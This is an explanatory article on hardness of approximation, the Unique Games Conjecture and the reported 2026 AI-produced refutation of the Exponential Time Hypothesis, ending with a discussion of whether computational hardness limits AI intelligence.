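These limits hardly depend on the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Dinur found a version of the PCP theorem in which the rewritten certificate is only slightly longer than the original. Brunner and colleagues use it to show that approximating Max-3-SAT beyond some constant ratio still takes nearly exponential time if an older and weaker hypothesis holds. The algorithms of October 2026 don't contradict that hypothesis.

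### The Unique Games Conjecture

Max-Cut is the problem of dividing the points of a graph into two groups so that as many lines as possible run between the groups. In the mid-1990s Michel Goemans and David Williamson found a method with an approximation ratio of about 0.878. It assigns each point an arrow of length one in a many-dimensional space, with the arrows of connected points set as far apart as possible. This relaxed problem is a semidefinite program, which is easy to solve. A random plane then splits the arrows into two groups. If the arrows of two connected points are at an angle θ, they contribute (1 − cos θ)/2 to the total in the relaxed problem. The plane separates them with probability θ/π, which is always at least 0.878 times that contribution.

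*Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) gives 16/17, about 0.941, as the ratio above which approximating Max-Cut is NP-hard without further assumptions. That left a range from 0.878 to 0.941 in which nobody could find an efficient algorithm or prove that none exists. In 2002, Subhash Khot proposed a conjecture that was later shown to close this range if true.

In a unique game, each line of a graph has a rule that pairs up the colours at its two ends, so the colour of one point determines the colour of its neighbour. If all the rules can hold at once, the game is easy to solve by trying each colour for one point, following the rules from there, and repeating this for any part of the graph not yet reached. Khot conjectured that the game becomes hard as soon as a few rules conflict. For any small ε and δ, given enough colours, it would be NP-hard to distinguish games in which a fraction 1 − ε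 of the rules can hold from games in which at most a fraction δ can.

If the conjecture is true, 0.878 is the best possible ratio for Max-Cut and 2 is the best possible for Vertex Cover. Prasad Raghavendra showed in 2008 that semidefinite programs would then also be optimal for every problem where the goal is to satisfy as many constraints of a given type as possible. The bounds in the table above don't depend on the conjecture.

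Experts disagreed for years about whether the Unique Games Conjecture was true, partly because a 2010 algorithm solves unique games in less than exponential time. Opinion shifted in 2018, when Khot, Dor Minzer, Muli Safra and others completed what *New series of proofs toward proving the Unique Games Conjecture* (2018) describes as half of a proof. They showed that it is NP-hard to distinguish games in which half the rules can hold from games in which almost none can. Boaz Barak of Harvard, who had been one of the main doubters, called this very strong evidence for the conjecture.

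### The proof claimed in October 2026

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an AI model, one of which claims to prove the conjecture. According to *What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026), the manuscript reduces 3-SAT to unique games in polynomial time for every choice of ε and δ, as the full conjecture requires. Its main new device is a code combined with random noise. The noise rarely disturbs an honest answer but exposes the dishonest answers that had defeated earlier attempts. This allowed the model to use a theorem from the 2018 work unchanged.

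The proof comes with 475 files for Lean, a program that mechanically checks every step of a formal argument. The files include proofs of the PCP theorem and Håstad's result on parity tests, so neither is assumed. Xie did not run the check, and no referee had reviewed the manuscript. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, writes that he is "pretty sure" the proof is correct but that apparently no human had yet understood it. His wife Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for most of her career, found the text nearly impossible to read without AI help. She also noted that OpenAI had released direct NP-hardness proofs, which do not use unique games, for Max-Cut and the other constraint problems.

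The formal check matters because the release contained mistakes. Huxiu's *7年心血恐被AI抢先，数学家带两名中国博士生，3天赶出95页论文* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day and repaired 14 because of a sign error. A proof checked in Lean can't contain such an error, although its formal statement might not match the conjecture. *Optimal Algorithms and Hardness for Max-Cut in Bounded Degree Graphs* (2026), from the same month, still lists the statement as a conjecture. It has probably now been proved, but mathematicians have not yet confirmed the proof independently.

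A human team had made progress just before. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) reports that Minzer heard rumours of OpenAI's proof on 11 September. Three days later, he and his students Yumou Fei and Shuo Wang posted an unpolished version of *On the Hardness of 4-to-1 Games with Perfect Completeness* (2026). The paper studies a variant in which the rules leave up to four choices and can all hold at once. Its result implies that finding a colouring of a graph with any fixed number of colours above three is NP-hard, even if the graph can be coloured with three.

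Even a confirmed proof would not establish anything about instances of practical size. Xie notes that the exponent of the reduction's running time grows like a tower of powers as the noise gets smaller. An exponent of just 100 could turn a formula with 1,000 variables into a game with 10³⁰⁰ points, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

### Heuristics without guarantees

A heuristic is a method that usually works well but has no useful guarantee. A simple one for finding short tours, called 2-opt, repeatedly replaces two legs with two that are shorter in total, until no swap helps. With contrived distances between n places, it can stop at a tour that is longer than the best by a factor that grows like √n. But on maps of random points, David Johnson and Lyle McGeoch found in the 1990s that it typically ends about 5% above a lower bound on the optimum. A more elaborate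 heuristic by Shen Lin and Brian Kernighan ended about 2% above that bound. Christofides' method ended about 10% above it, even though it guarantees a tour at most 3/2 times as long as the best.

The best heuristics do much better still. Gwern cites a tour of 1,904,711 places around the world that was within 0.0474% of the optimum by 2007. The tour is about 7.5 million kilometres long, and at most about 3,600 kilometres longer than the best one. Nobody knows the best tour, but the cutting-plane method gives a lower bound on its length, which limits the error. A heuristic's solution to one instance can therefore be proven close to optimal after it is found, even if the heuristic has no such guarantee for instances in general.

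An algorithm can also be efficient in theory but too slow in practice. In 1996, Arora and Joseph Mitchell found polynomial-time algorithms that solve the traveling salesman problem to any desired accuracy for points on a flat map. These algorithms are far too slow at the accuracies route planners need, so route planners use heuristics.

An inapproximability theorem excludes only a guarantee that holds for every instance. An AI that schedules deliveries could still find good schedules for the instances it gets.

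### Protein folding

A protein is a chain of amino acids, often several hundred long, that folds into a particular three-dimensional shape. Many proteins fold in less than a second. Cyrus Levinthal pointed out in the 1960s that a protein can't find its shape by trying every possible one. If each link in a chain of 100 could take three positions, there would be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ shapes, and trying 10¹³ of them a second would take over 10²⁷ years.

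In the 1990s computer scientists proved that several simplified versions of the protein-folding problem are NP-hard. In the best-known version, each amino acid is a bead that either repels water or doesn't, and the chain lies along the lines of a cubic grid. The best fold is the one with the most contacts between water-repelling beads that aren't next to each other on the chain. Bonnie Berger and Tom Leighton proved in 1998 that finding this fold is NP-hard. William Hart and Sorin Istrail had already found a fast algorithm that guarantees 3/8 of the maximum number of contacts, but a fold with that many contacts may have a very different shape from the correct one.

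AlphaFold 2, a neural network from Google DeepMind, nevertheless predicted most structures well in the 2020 round of CASP, a blind test on proteins whose structures had not yet been published. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper et al., 2021) reports a median backbone error of 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of an atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best method.

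The hardness proofs and AlphaFold's success are compatible because they concern different problems. The proofs cover every possible sequence, including those built to encode a hard puzzle, but living things contain only a tiny and unusual selection. A protein that folded slowly or into a different shape each time would usually be useless to the organism, so evolution has favoured sequences that fold quickly and reliably. If finding the best fold of an artificial sequence is intractable, the molecule itself will probably get stuck in some other shape.

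AlphaFold also has information that the simplified problem leaves out. It learned from the roughly 170,000 structures experimenters had determined by then, and for each new protein it looks up related sequences from other species. If two positions tend to mutate together across species, they probably touch in the folded protein, because a change in one requires a matching change in the other. The network doesn't search the possible folds for the one with the lowest energy, which is the problem the theorems are about.

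AlphaFold doesn't guarantee that its predictions are correct, but it estimates how reliable they are. It rated its predictions as confident for about 58% of the amino acids in human proteins. Many of the rest are in stretches with no fixed shape. AlphaFold is less reliable for proteins with few known relatives, and it doesn't show how a chain folds into its final shape. It also tends to give one shape for proteins that have several. Devlina Chakravarty and Lauren Porter tested it in 2022 on proteins that switch between two folds, and 94% of its predictions matched one fold but not the other. AlphaFold 3, from 2024, also covers DNA and small molecules but still predicts static structures. These gaps come from the training data and the way the network works, and other systems have begun to address them. BioEmu, which Microsoft researchers published in 2025, generates a range of shapes for one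 protein.

### AI systems that find new limits

AI has also helped to prove tighter limits on approximation. In *Reinforced Generation of Combinatorial Structures*, Ansh Nagda, Prabhakar Raghavan and Abhradeep Thakurta (2025) used AlphaEvolve to search for gadgets, the small building blocks of reductions, such as the four clauses that replace a parity test in Håstad's proof. AlphaEvolve is a Google DeepMind system that uses a language model to rewrite programs repeatedly and keeps the versions that score best. A better gadget preserves more of the gap when one problem is translated into another, so it proves a stronger limit.

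For Max-4-Cut, which divides a graph into four groups instead of two, AlphaEvolve found a gadget with 19 points. Some of its lines have more than a thousand times the weight of others, so a person would be unlikely to design it by hand. It implies that guaranteeing a ratio above 0.987 is NP-hard, where the previous limit was 0.9883. For three groups, the system reached 0.9649, which improved on earlier gadgets, but others had already proved a stronger limit of 16/17 by a different method. For the metric travelling-salesman problem, a new gadget raised the limit from 117/116 to 111/110. Guaranteeing a tour within 0.9% of the optimum is therefore NP-hard, while the best algorithm guarantees a tour within slightly under 50% of it, so most of the gap remains.

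The search for gadgets is computationally hard. Checking one with 19 points by brute force can require going through 4¹⁹, or about 275 billion, ways to divide it into groups. The team also had AlphaEvolve speed up the checking program, in some cases by a factor of 10,000, and then confirmed the final gadgets with the slow, simple version. Anyone can repeat that check, so the result doesn't depend on trusting the AI. People supplied the overall proofs that use the gadgets.

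By 2026, AI models were producing whole proofs of this kind. OpenAI announced ten results that August in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. One is "polynomial-factor hardness of approximation" for the closest vector problem, as quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. The problem is to find the point of a regular grid in n dimensions that is nearest to a given location. Ciphers designed to withstand quantum computers depend on related problems, but with looser approximation ratios. Earlier theorems make NP-hardness very unlikely beyond a ratio of about √n, so the new result doesn't prove those ciphers secure.

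The same models also find better approximation algorithms. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue by the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, lists an algorithm that combines a given set of strings into a text at most twice as long as the shortest one that contains them all. The best earlier guarantee was about 2.47 times as long. The catalogue also lists new hardness results for colouring and for dividing networks into sparsely connected parts. Fortnow repeats OpenAI's warning that results without a formal proof may contain errors.

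## The 2026 refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Even if P differs from NP, solving 3-SAT might take much less than exponential time. But for 27 years, most computer scientists assumed that the time grows exponentially with the number of variables. In October 2026, AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic produced algorithms whose running time grows slightly more slowly than that. The assumed limit was very probably never there, although the new algorithms would be faster than the old ones only on formulas too large to exist.

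### The hypothesis and its uses

Trying every assignment to the n variables of a 3-SAT formula takes about 2ⁿ steps. Since the 1980s researchers have found algorithms that lower the base of this exponential. The best of them takes about 1.307ⁿ steps, or 2 to the power 0.386n. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi conjectured that such improvements can't bring the base arbitrarily close to 1. Formally, their Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) is that for some fixed ε above zero, no algorithm solves every 3-SAT instance with n variables in time 2 to the power εn. Because ε could be very small, an algorithm that took 1.01ⁿ steps wouldn't by itself have refuted ETH.

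The ETH was useful because it turned reductions into estimates of running time. For example, the reduction from 3-SAT to Independent Set produces at most three points per clause. If the number of clauses is proportional to the number of variables, n, then an Independent Set algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than the number of points would give a 3-SAT algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than n, which would contradict the ETH. But a formula can have more than n³ clauses. In 2001 Impagliazzo, Paturi and Francis Zane extended the argument to all 3-SAT formulas with the sparsification lemma. It splits any 3-SAT formula into at most 2 to the power δn formulas, each with at most a constant times n clauses, so that the original has a solution exactly when at least one of the new formulas does. δ can be any positive number, but the constant grows as δ shrinks.

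The ETH also gave limits for problems that aren't usually thought of as exponential. Checking every group of k people for a clique takes about Nᵏ steps in a network of N people, and the ETH implied that nobody could do much better. The proof divides the m clauses of a sparse formula into k groups. Each group gets one point for every setting of its variables that satisfies its clauses, and two points from different groups are joined if they agree on the variables they share. A clique of k points is then a solution of the formula. Each group has at most 2 to the power 3m/k points, so an algorithm that found the clique in N to the power k/1,000 steps would solve the formula in roughly 2 to the power 0.003m steps. Ever smaller fractions of k would bring the time below any fixed exponential in m, which the ETH ruled out.

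Researchers proved limits like these for hundreds of problems, in areas from databases to computational biology. Anthropic says that over 800 papers rely on the ETH, according to Geekweek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy* (2026).

### Two proofs from the same day

OpenAI announced a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis on 26 October 2026, and Anthropic published another within hours. According to Anthropic's account, reported in Tamindir's *Yapay Zekanın 27 Yıllık Bilgisayar Bilimi Hipotezini Çürüttüğü İddia Edildi*, an internal research version of its Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October without human input. OpenAI says its own model produced its proof on the same date.

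Both algorithms count the solutions of a 3-SAT formula, which is at least as hard as deciding whether there are any. Both take time 2 to the power O(n log log n/√log n), where the O stands for an unspecified constant factor. Anthropic's theorem is explicit about where the constant sits, as Wu and Wang (2026), in *Circuit Lower Bounds for Extended Gate Bases from Subexponential Counting*, restate it. For a formula with N variables, M clauses and at most k entries per clause, the exponent is at most C times the smaller of two quantities:

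- k²N log log N/√log N
- kM/√log M

The constant C is the same for every k, and the logarithms are to base 2. The second quantity gives a slightly better bound when the number of clauses is proportional to the number of variables. In both cases the exponent is n multiplied by a factor that shrinks towards zero as n grows. This factor eventually drops below any positive ε, so no ε satisfies the ETH.

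Each company also supplied a version that the proof checker Lean can verify. OpenAI's formal version establishes a slightly weaker bound than its paper, but Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* notes that this bound still refutes the ETH. Stefan Szeider of TU Wien, quoted by Tamindir, expects the proof to survive review, but points out that people still have to check whether the statement proved in Lean matches the claim in the paper.

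Impagliazzo and Paturi are organising an independent review with Ryan Williams of MIT. Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* reports that the three said nobody should take their involvement as certification, and that they asked OpenAI for all its raw data. OpenAI agreed to publish the data and to pay for a conference. The day before the announcement, a panel of mathematical advisers had recommended that companies not choose reviewers in advance, because doing so gives some researchers earlier access than others.

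The review does not appear to have produced a verdict by late November, and papers differ in how cautiously they treat the result. Brunner and colleagues write that the algorithms "refute" the ETH. *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (Molter, 2026) includes the condition "if the reported bounds hold". *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (Dias and Lima, 2026) assumes OpenAI's proofs are correct without assessing them. The refutation is unlikely to be wrong, since two models arrived at the same running time by different proofs and Lean accepted both.

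Williams, who had publicly doubted the hypothesis for years, told AFP that he felt vindicated (*Shock, vindication, regret*, The Standard). Paturi was surprised but didn't think the research built around the ETH would disappear. Impagliazzo would have preferred a human discoverer who could explain the thinking behind the proof, and whose hand he could have shaken. NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory*, citing WIRED, reports that about 50 papers by Daniel Lokshtanov of the University of California, Santa Barbara, might become irrelevant or need another look.

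### How the algorithms work

Anthropic's algorithm turns counting a formula's solutions into a sum over a network of tables. In a formula with two clauses, "x or y" and "y or z", the first clause becomes a table with one entry for each value of y. If y is true, x can take either value, so the entry is 2. If y is false, x must be true, so the entry is 1. The second clause gives the same table, with z in place of x. Multiplying the matching entries and adding the products gives 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5 solutions. The sum has two terms, rather than one for each of the eight assignments, because only the shared variable y needs enumerating.

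A large formula has K tables, and every pair shares the same number of bits. Each setting of the shared bits selects one entry from each table, and the number of solutions is the sum, over all settings, of the product of those entries. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, calls this the clique sum. Trying every setting would take too long, since a tangled formula has far more shared bits than variables.

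The two tables at the ends of a link must agree on the bits they share. The algorithm rewrites a whole set of these agreement tests as an exactly equal sum of simpler terms, some with a minus sign. For each term, the tables can be combined in an order that takes little computation, even though no such order exists for the original.

Replacing one calculation with several can save work, as it does in matrix multiplication. The usual way to multiply two 2-by-2 matrices takes eight multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found seven products of sums and differences of the entries that can be added and subtracted to give the same answer. Applying this method to blocks within blocks lowers the time for n-by-n matrices from n³ to about n to the power 2.81. The clique sum with three tables is a matrix multiplication problem, and Anthropic's algorithm does something similar with many more tables.

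Within each term, the algorithm then merges groups of tables into larger ones. This leaves a smaller network of the same kind, and the algorithm repeats the whole procedure on it. Each extra level of recursion squares K, the number of tables the algorithm can handle, and divides the exponent per shared bit by about √2. Squaring K doubles log K, so the exponent shrinks in proportion to 1/√log K, which explains the √log n in the running time. The extra log log n comes from the sparsification step that formulas with many clauses need first.

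OpenAI's paper contains two algorithms. The one in its main text connects the formula to easier ones through an adjustable number T. In an example that Dias and Lima work through, the formula is again "x or y" and "y or z", but the y in the second clause is replaced by a blend, (1 − T) times y plus T times z. The count is then 5 − 2T, a straight line in T. At T = 1 the second clause involves only z, so the problem splits into one part with three solutions and another with one, and the count is 3 × 1 = 3. The line has slope −2, so the count at T = 0, the original problem, must be 5.

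Real formulas give a curve instead of a straight line, and reconstructing it requires several values of T and several rates of change at each. The rates of change take a lot of computation because they restore the links that the blending had removed. This method's exponent is slightly worse than the announced one. OpenAI proves its best bound in an appendix, using a different method that combines tables along a network.

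### When the new algorithms would be faster

The size of the improvement depends on the factor log log n/√log n. With the hidden constant set to 1 and logarithms to base 2, it shrinks very slowly:

| Variables, n | log log n/√log n |
|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.97 |
| 2⁶⁴, about 10¹⁹ | 0.75 |
| 2²⁵⁶, about 10⁷⁷ | 0.50 |
| 2¹⁰²⁴, about 10³⁰⁸ | 0.31 |
| 2⁴⁰⁹⁶, about 10¹²³³ | 0.19 |

For a million variables, the new bound would be about 2 to the power 967,000, compared with 2 to the power 386,000 for the best older algorithm. Between 16 and 65,536 variables, the exponent is larger than the number of variables, so the bound is worse than trying every assignment. The new bound doesn't beat the older one until there are about 2⁵⁵⁸ variables, far more than the roughly 2²⁶⁶ atoms in the observable universe.

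Assuming a hidden constant of 1 is also far too optimistic. For 3-SAT, the k² in Anthropic's theorem contributes a factor of 9, so even if C were 1, the bound would not beat trying every assignment until a formula had about 2 to the power of 15,750 variables. OpenAI's paper gives no constants, so Dias and Lima worked them out from the proof in its appendix. For formulas whose number of clauses is at most a fixed multiple of the number of variables, the proven running time stays above 2ⁿ until the variables and clauses together number more than 2 to the power of a billion.

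An algorithm's crossover point is the input size at which it overtakes older algorithms that are asymptotically slower. Majdoddin estimates that Anthropic's algorithm, as published, overtakes the best known methods for general 3-SAT when a formula has 2 to the power of 2.2 trillion variables. With a series of improvements, he lowers this to about 2 to the power of 8.6 billion. A computer could store that number in about a gigabyte, but a formula with that many variables would not fit in the universe.

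For formulas with only one clause per variable, the improved crossover is about 2⁴²⁰ clauses, which is still far too large to reach in practice. Random formulas become hard only at around four clauses per variable.

These estimates come from a single-author preprint that Majdoddin wrote with two Claude models, which developed the proofs and ran the calculations under his direction. He computes the crossovers from only the main term of the running time, so the true values could be higher. A separate note by Tulsyan gives the same value for the unimproved algorithm at one clause per variable, 2 to the power 33,858 clauses, and Majdoddin's model exactly reproduces a figure that Szeider had calculated for denser formulas. The algorithms would be useless in practice even if the exponent in the estimate for general 3-SAT were wrong by a factor of a million.

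The algorithm's structure determines the size of the crossover. For general formulas, the exponent per shared bit must fall to around 1/10,000 before the algorithm beats the best known ones. Since the exponent shrinks like 1/√log K, log K must reach about 10⁸, even ignoring constants. Majdoddin also proves that no algorithm in a class that includes Anthropic's recursion can beat the best known algorithms on general 3-SAT below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables, whatever its constants. A practical version would therefore need a new idea. OpenAI's method falls outside this class, but its estimated crossovers are even larger than those of Anthropic's published algorithm for formulas with one clause per variable.

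Ciphers are safe from these algorithms for the same reason. Trying every 128-bit key takes 2¹²⁸ steps. Writing the cipher as a 3-SAT formula requires thousands of variables, and at that size the new bound is far greater than 2¹²⁸. Tamindir reports that one of Williams's first questions to OpenAI was whether the result broke any encryption, and that the company was reasonably confident it didn't. Impagliazzo told AFP that the result doesn't threaten security but that future extensions might require stronger encryption.

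### What still stands

The refutation leaves P versus NP open. For a million variables, a polynomial such as n¹⁰ is about 2¹⁹⁹, far below 2 to the power 967,000. On 27 November 2026, The Block's *AI math breakthroughs revive Bitcoin security fears, but practical threat remains unproven* quoted analysts who still described P versus NP as unsolved.

AI models have also produced evidence for computational hardness. On 23 November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP that Leslie Valiant proposed in the late 1970s. Polynomial-size circuits of additions and multiplications can compute the determinant of an n × n grid of numbers. Valiant conjectured that such circuits can't compute the permanent, which is the same sum without the minus signs. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that the proofs establish a minimum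 circuit size for the permanent that grows faster than any polynomial but slower than an exponential, while the best known circuits have size around 2ⁿ.

Most of the limits that researchers derived from the ETH also survive in a slightly weaker form. In 1990, nine years before the ETH, Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt proposed the Satisfiability Hypothesis (SH), that no algorithm solves satisfiability for formulas of length L in time 2 to the power L^(1−ε), for any fixed ε above zero. An exponent of L^0.99 would contradict SH, but the 2026 algorithms' exponent of L/√log L does not, because √log L eventually grows more slowly than any fixed power of L, even L^0.01.

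Within days of the announcement, several researchers proposed "Weak ETH", a similar hypothesis about 3-SAT stated in terms of the number of variables. Brunner and colleagues prove that it is equivalent to SH, so the field already had a replacement for ETH. They also give a general rule for recovering the old limits. If a reduction turns a formula of size s into an instance of size about s^b, then under SH no algorithm solves the target problem in time 2^(N^c) for any c < 1/b, where N is the instance size.

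| Problem | The ETH excluded exponents that grow more slowly than | SH excludes, for example |
|---|---|---|
| Independent Set on n points | n | n^0.99 |
| Round trip through n points of a network without crossings | √n | n^0.49 |
| Shortest tour of n points in three-dimensional space | n^(2/3) | n^0.66 |
| Clique in a k-by-k grid, one point per row | k log k | k^0.99 |

Brunner and colleagues use these results to answer a WIRED headline that called decades of research "irrelevant". For the first three problems in the table, the loss is too small to matter for most purposes, but it is larger for the last. There are kᵏ, or 2^(k log k), ways to choose one point from each row, and under the ETH no algorithm could be essentially faster than trying them all. Lower bounds based on SH don't capture logarithmic factors in the exponent, so SH would permit an algorithm that takes only 2ᵏ steps.

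Szeider proposes adopting the old limit for this problem as a separate hypothesis, since the new algorithms are not known to break it. Molter uses an older assumption, FPT ≠ W[1]. It states that no algorithm finds a clique of k people among n in time F(k) × n^c, where F can be any computable function but c must be the same for every k. From this he proves limits for seven problems, and for six of them the exponent has the same form as under the ETH.

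The Strong ETH, a related hypothesis, held that k-SAT, with up to k entries per clause, takes nearly 2ⁿ steps once k is large enough. If the new algorithms are correct, it is also false, because they take subexponential time for every fixed k. A version of the hypothesis for clauses of unlimited length remains open. Majdoddin observes that a hypothesis about satisfying as many clauses as possible in sparse formulas fails too.

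The faster algorithms also give new proofs of hardness, through a method Williams developed. If small circuits could describe the solutions of certain enormous formulas, a program could guess such a circuit and use the fast counter to check that the solution it describes satisfies every clause. This would solve some problems faster than a known theorem about running times allows, so the small circuits can't exist. Wu and Wang use this method with Anthropic's theorem to show that certain problems need circuits with slightly more than a constant times m gates, for infinitely many input lengths m. Those problems belong to a class much larger than NP, so the result doesn't bear directly on P versus NP.

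SH might also be false. Impagliazzo expects improvements and generalisations, as usually happens after a first breakthrough. There is some evidence that the present methods won't refute SH. Majdoddin proves that a restricted class of algorithms like Anthropic's, with two balanced merges, can't save a fixed power of n in the exponent. Dias and Lima show that one version of OpenAI's method takes at least 2 to the power c√n steps, for some constant c, on random formulas with more than three clauses per variable. An algorithm that achieved that running time on all formulas would still refute SH. Brunner and colleagues already discuss weaker hypotheses that could replace SH if it is false.

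## Whether computational hardness limits intelligence

The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis did not make large 3-SAT formulas any easier to solve in practice. Some writers have argued that hardness of this kind will keep AI from becoming much more capable than people. Their argument has three premises:

1. A system becomes more intelligent by solving larger instances of hard problems.
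2. The cost of solving these problems grows exponentially with their size.
3. Computing resources don't grow fast enough to make up for this.

The conclusion is that each gain in capability is smaller than the last, and that the gains shrink towards nothing.

### Naam's and Myhrvold's versions

In *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, Naam argues against the idea that an AI could keep redesigning itself, faster each time, until it was vastly superhuman, because "most real-world problems don't scale linearly". His main example is simulating molecules. A dollar buys trillions of times more computing power than it did in the 1950s, but these simulations are still difficult because the exact equations are impractical to solve for more than a few electrons. Naam suspects that designing a mind is hard in a similar way.

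In Naam's original post, an AI could only design a successor less intelligent than itself. Gwern objects that the AI could always do better by copying itself. In his updated version, Naam has the first successor 40% more intelligent than the AI that designed it. The next gains 19%, and the gains keep shrinking, so intelligence never more than doubles overall.

These figures follow from a simple model. Suppose that designing a mind of level I takes I² units of work, and that a human team of level 1 does four units, enough to design an AI of level 2. That AI works twice as well as the team, so it does eight units in the same time, enough to design an AI of level √8, or about 2.83. The next AI does 11.3 units, enough for level 3.36. The levels approach 4, because an AI of level 4 does 16 units, just enough to design another mind of level 4.

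In *the singularity is still closer than it appears*, the novelist William Hertling (2014) compared the question to the Drake equation, which estimates the number of civilisations in the galaxy by multiplying factors that nobody knows precisely. The square law in Naam's model is a similarly uncertain factor.

In Scientific American's *What the History of Math Can Teach Us about the Future of AI*, Myhrvold instead concluded from hardness that people who can extend the range of solvable problems will have work, "at least for now". He pointed out that NASA employs far more programmers and mathematicians today than it employed human calculators in the 1960s. But in *The Myth of The Innovation Menace*, Myhrvold (2018) expected people to build machines smarter than themselves one day, so he was defending jobs, not predicting a ceiling on AI. His inference also has a gap, because a problem that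 is hard for every computer is hard for people as well, and they keep the work only if they are better than machines at finding ways around the difficulty. The AI models that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis were doing the kind of work he had in mind for people.

### What ten times more computing power buys

Suppose solving an instance of size n takes 2^(cn) steps, where c is a constant that depends on the problem and the method. A budget of R steps is enough for instances up to size (log₂ R)/c. Multiplying the budget by ten therefore increases the solvable size by (log₂ 10)/c, or about 3.3/c.

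| Increase in computing power | Added size if c = 1 | Added size if c = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.3 | 330 |
| 1,000 times | 10 | 1,000 |
| 10 billion times | 33 | 3,300 |

The last row corresponds to ten years of growth at tenfold a year. Guessing an n-bit cipher key has a c of 1, but many practical problems have a much smaller c. Computing the tour of the 81,998 Korean bars took about 44 processor years, or roughly 2⁶⁰ steps at a billion steps a second. If the cost grew exponentially from a single step, c would be about 0.0007, although we can't tell from one tour how the cost grows.

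A small c doesn't change the percentage gain from more computing power, however. A supercomputer that performs 10¹⁸ steps a second can do about 2⁸⁵ in a year, which is enough to solve a problem of size 85 if c is 1 and size 8,500 if c is 0.01. Ten times more computing power increases either size by about 4%, which is about 3 in the first case and 330 in the second. The value of that increase depends on the task. Three more bits are useless against a 128-bit key, but a delivery company that can plan for 330 more addresses may gain a good deal.

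The example also shows a flaw in the argument's conclusion. If computing power grows tenfold every year, the solvable size increases by the same amount every year, and only the percentage gain shrinks. These yearly increases would shrink towards zero only if computing power grew more slowly than exponentially.

A better method lowers c. Halving c doubles the solvable size, while doing the same with hardware would require squaring the number of steps. For 3-SAT, the best practical method has an exponent of 0.386n, so it can handle 2.6 times as many variables as trying every assignment in the same number of steps. Genewein and colleagues note that giving a brute-force search more computing power fails in nearly every realistic domain, including chess, and that the breakthroughs came from searching more efficiently. A capable AI could look for such improvements itself, but some problems may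 not have any. After more than two decades of attempts, the best published way to recover a 128-bit AES key is only about four times faster than trying every key.

### Whether intelligence means solving larger instances

In the Brain Inspired podcast interview *BI 240 Cristopher Moore*, the complexity researcher doubts that the brain as a whole is trying to solve mathematically well-defined problems. Someone who calms an angry customer or notices that a colleague has misunderstood the task isn't obviously solving such a problem. Myhrvold himself describes intelligence as a huge collection of tasks that differ widely in complexity, which fits poorly with the idea that all of it depends on solving hard search problems.

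A system can also become more useful without solving larger problem instances. Genewein and colleagues list advantages of digital systems that increase with computing power. Language models can already take in several books within seconds. An AI can have a much larger working memory than a person, copy itself along with everything it has learned, and share experience among the copies. Gwern gives the example of Go. A human world champion needs more than 15 years of training and is the best of millions who took up the game, while a champion program can be copied to another computer. If effective compute grew ten-billionfold over a decade, the compute that runs one copy of an AI today could run ten billion copies, more than there are people.

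Naam finds in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that running many agents in parallel solves many problems faster, but that the gains on harder problems often diminish extremely quickly and may stop altogether. This could happen if each extra step in difficulty halves an agent's chance of success, because doubling the number of independent attempts would then make up for only one step. The number of attempts needed would grow exponentially with difficulty, even if the task had nothing to do with NP-completeness.

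This arithmetic need not apply to agents that divide a problem up or build on one another's partial results. Noah Smith, who published the post on his blog, notes that many people attribute OpenAI's 2026 result on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow to a large swarm of agents. Naam says there is less experimental data than he would like. So the premise that intelligence means solving larger instances is false as a general claim, but it may hold for some of the most valuable tasks, such as difficult research.

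### Whether the costs are exponential

Gwern's main objection to the second premise is that the hardness theorems cover exact answers to the worst instances, while practical work needs good answers to ordinary ones. SAT solvers, route planners and AlphaFold all succeed this way. Genewein and colleagues agree that many complexity limits are worst-case bounds and that approximate solutions often need far less computation.

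Some problems are also hard in the average case, not just the worst case. Almost every key of a good cipher is hard to find, and random 3-SAT formulas near the threshold are hard for every known exact solver. The investment firm Pebblebed argues on its website that hard problems occur often enough in natural settings that they will probably limit AIs, just as they limit people. Complexity results do help predict which tasks will need more computation. For example, sorting a list takes about n log n steps, while simulating a quantum system exactly takes exponentially many. Gwern therefore goes too far in concluding that complexity classes offer little guidance about the capabilities of people or AIs.

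In chemistry, Naam's own example, the computation required mostly grows polynomially with the size of the system, N, if an approximation is acceptable. The fastest methods he mentions scale as N², so ten times more computing power handles systems 3.2 times as large. The standard high-accuracy method, CCSD(T), scales as N⁷, so the same increase allows molecules only 39% larger. Each further tenfold increase adds another 39%, so a ten-billionfold increase would allow molecules about 27 times as large.

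Naam replies that approximate methods can give wrong answers, which matters for an AI that is redesigning itself. In some materials and in the active sites of some enzymes, electrons influence one another so strongly that the usual approximations fail. Gwern suggests that a quantum computer with a few hundred qubits could simulate systems that ordinary computers can't. A chemist can also replace a hard calculation with an experiment by making the molecule and measuring it. But when a process is too complex to simulate accurately, an AI has to wait for the experiment, and Genewein and colleagues count this delay among the fundamental limits on a superintelligence.

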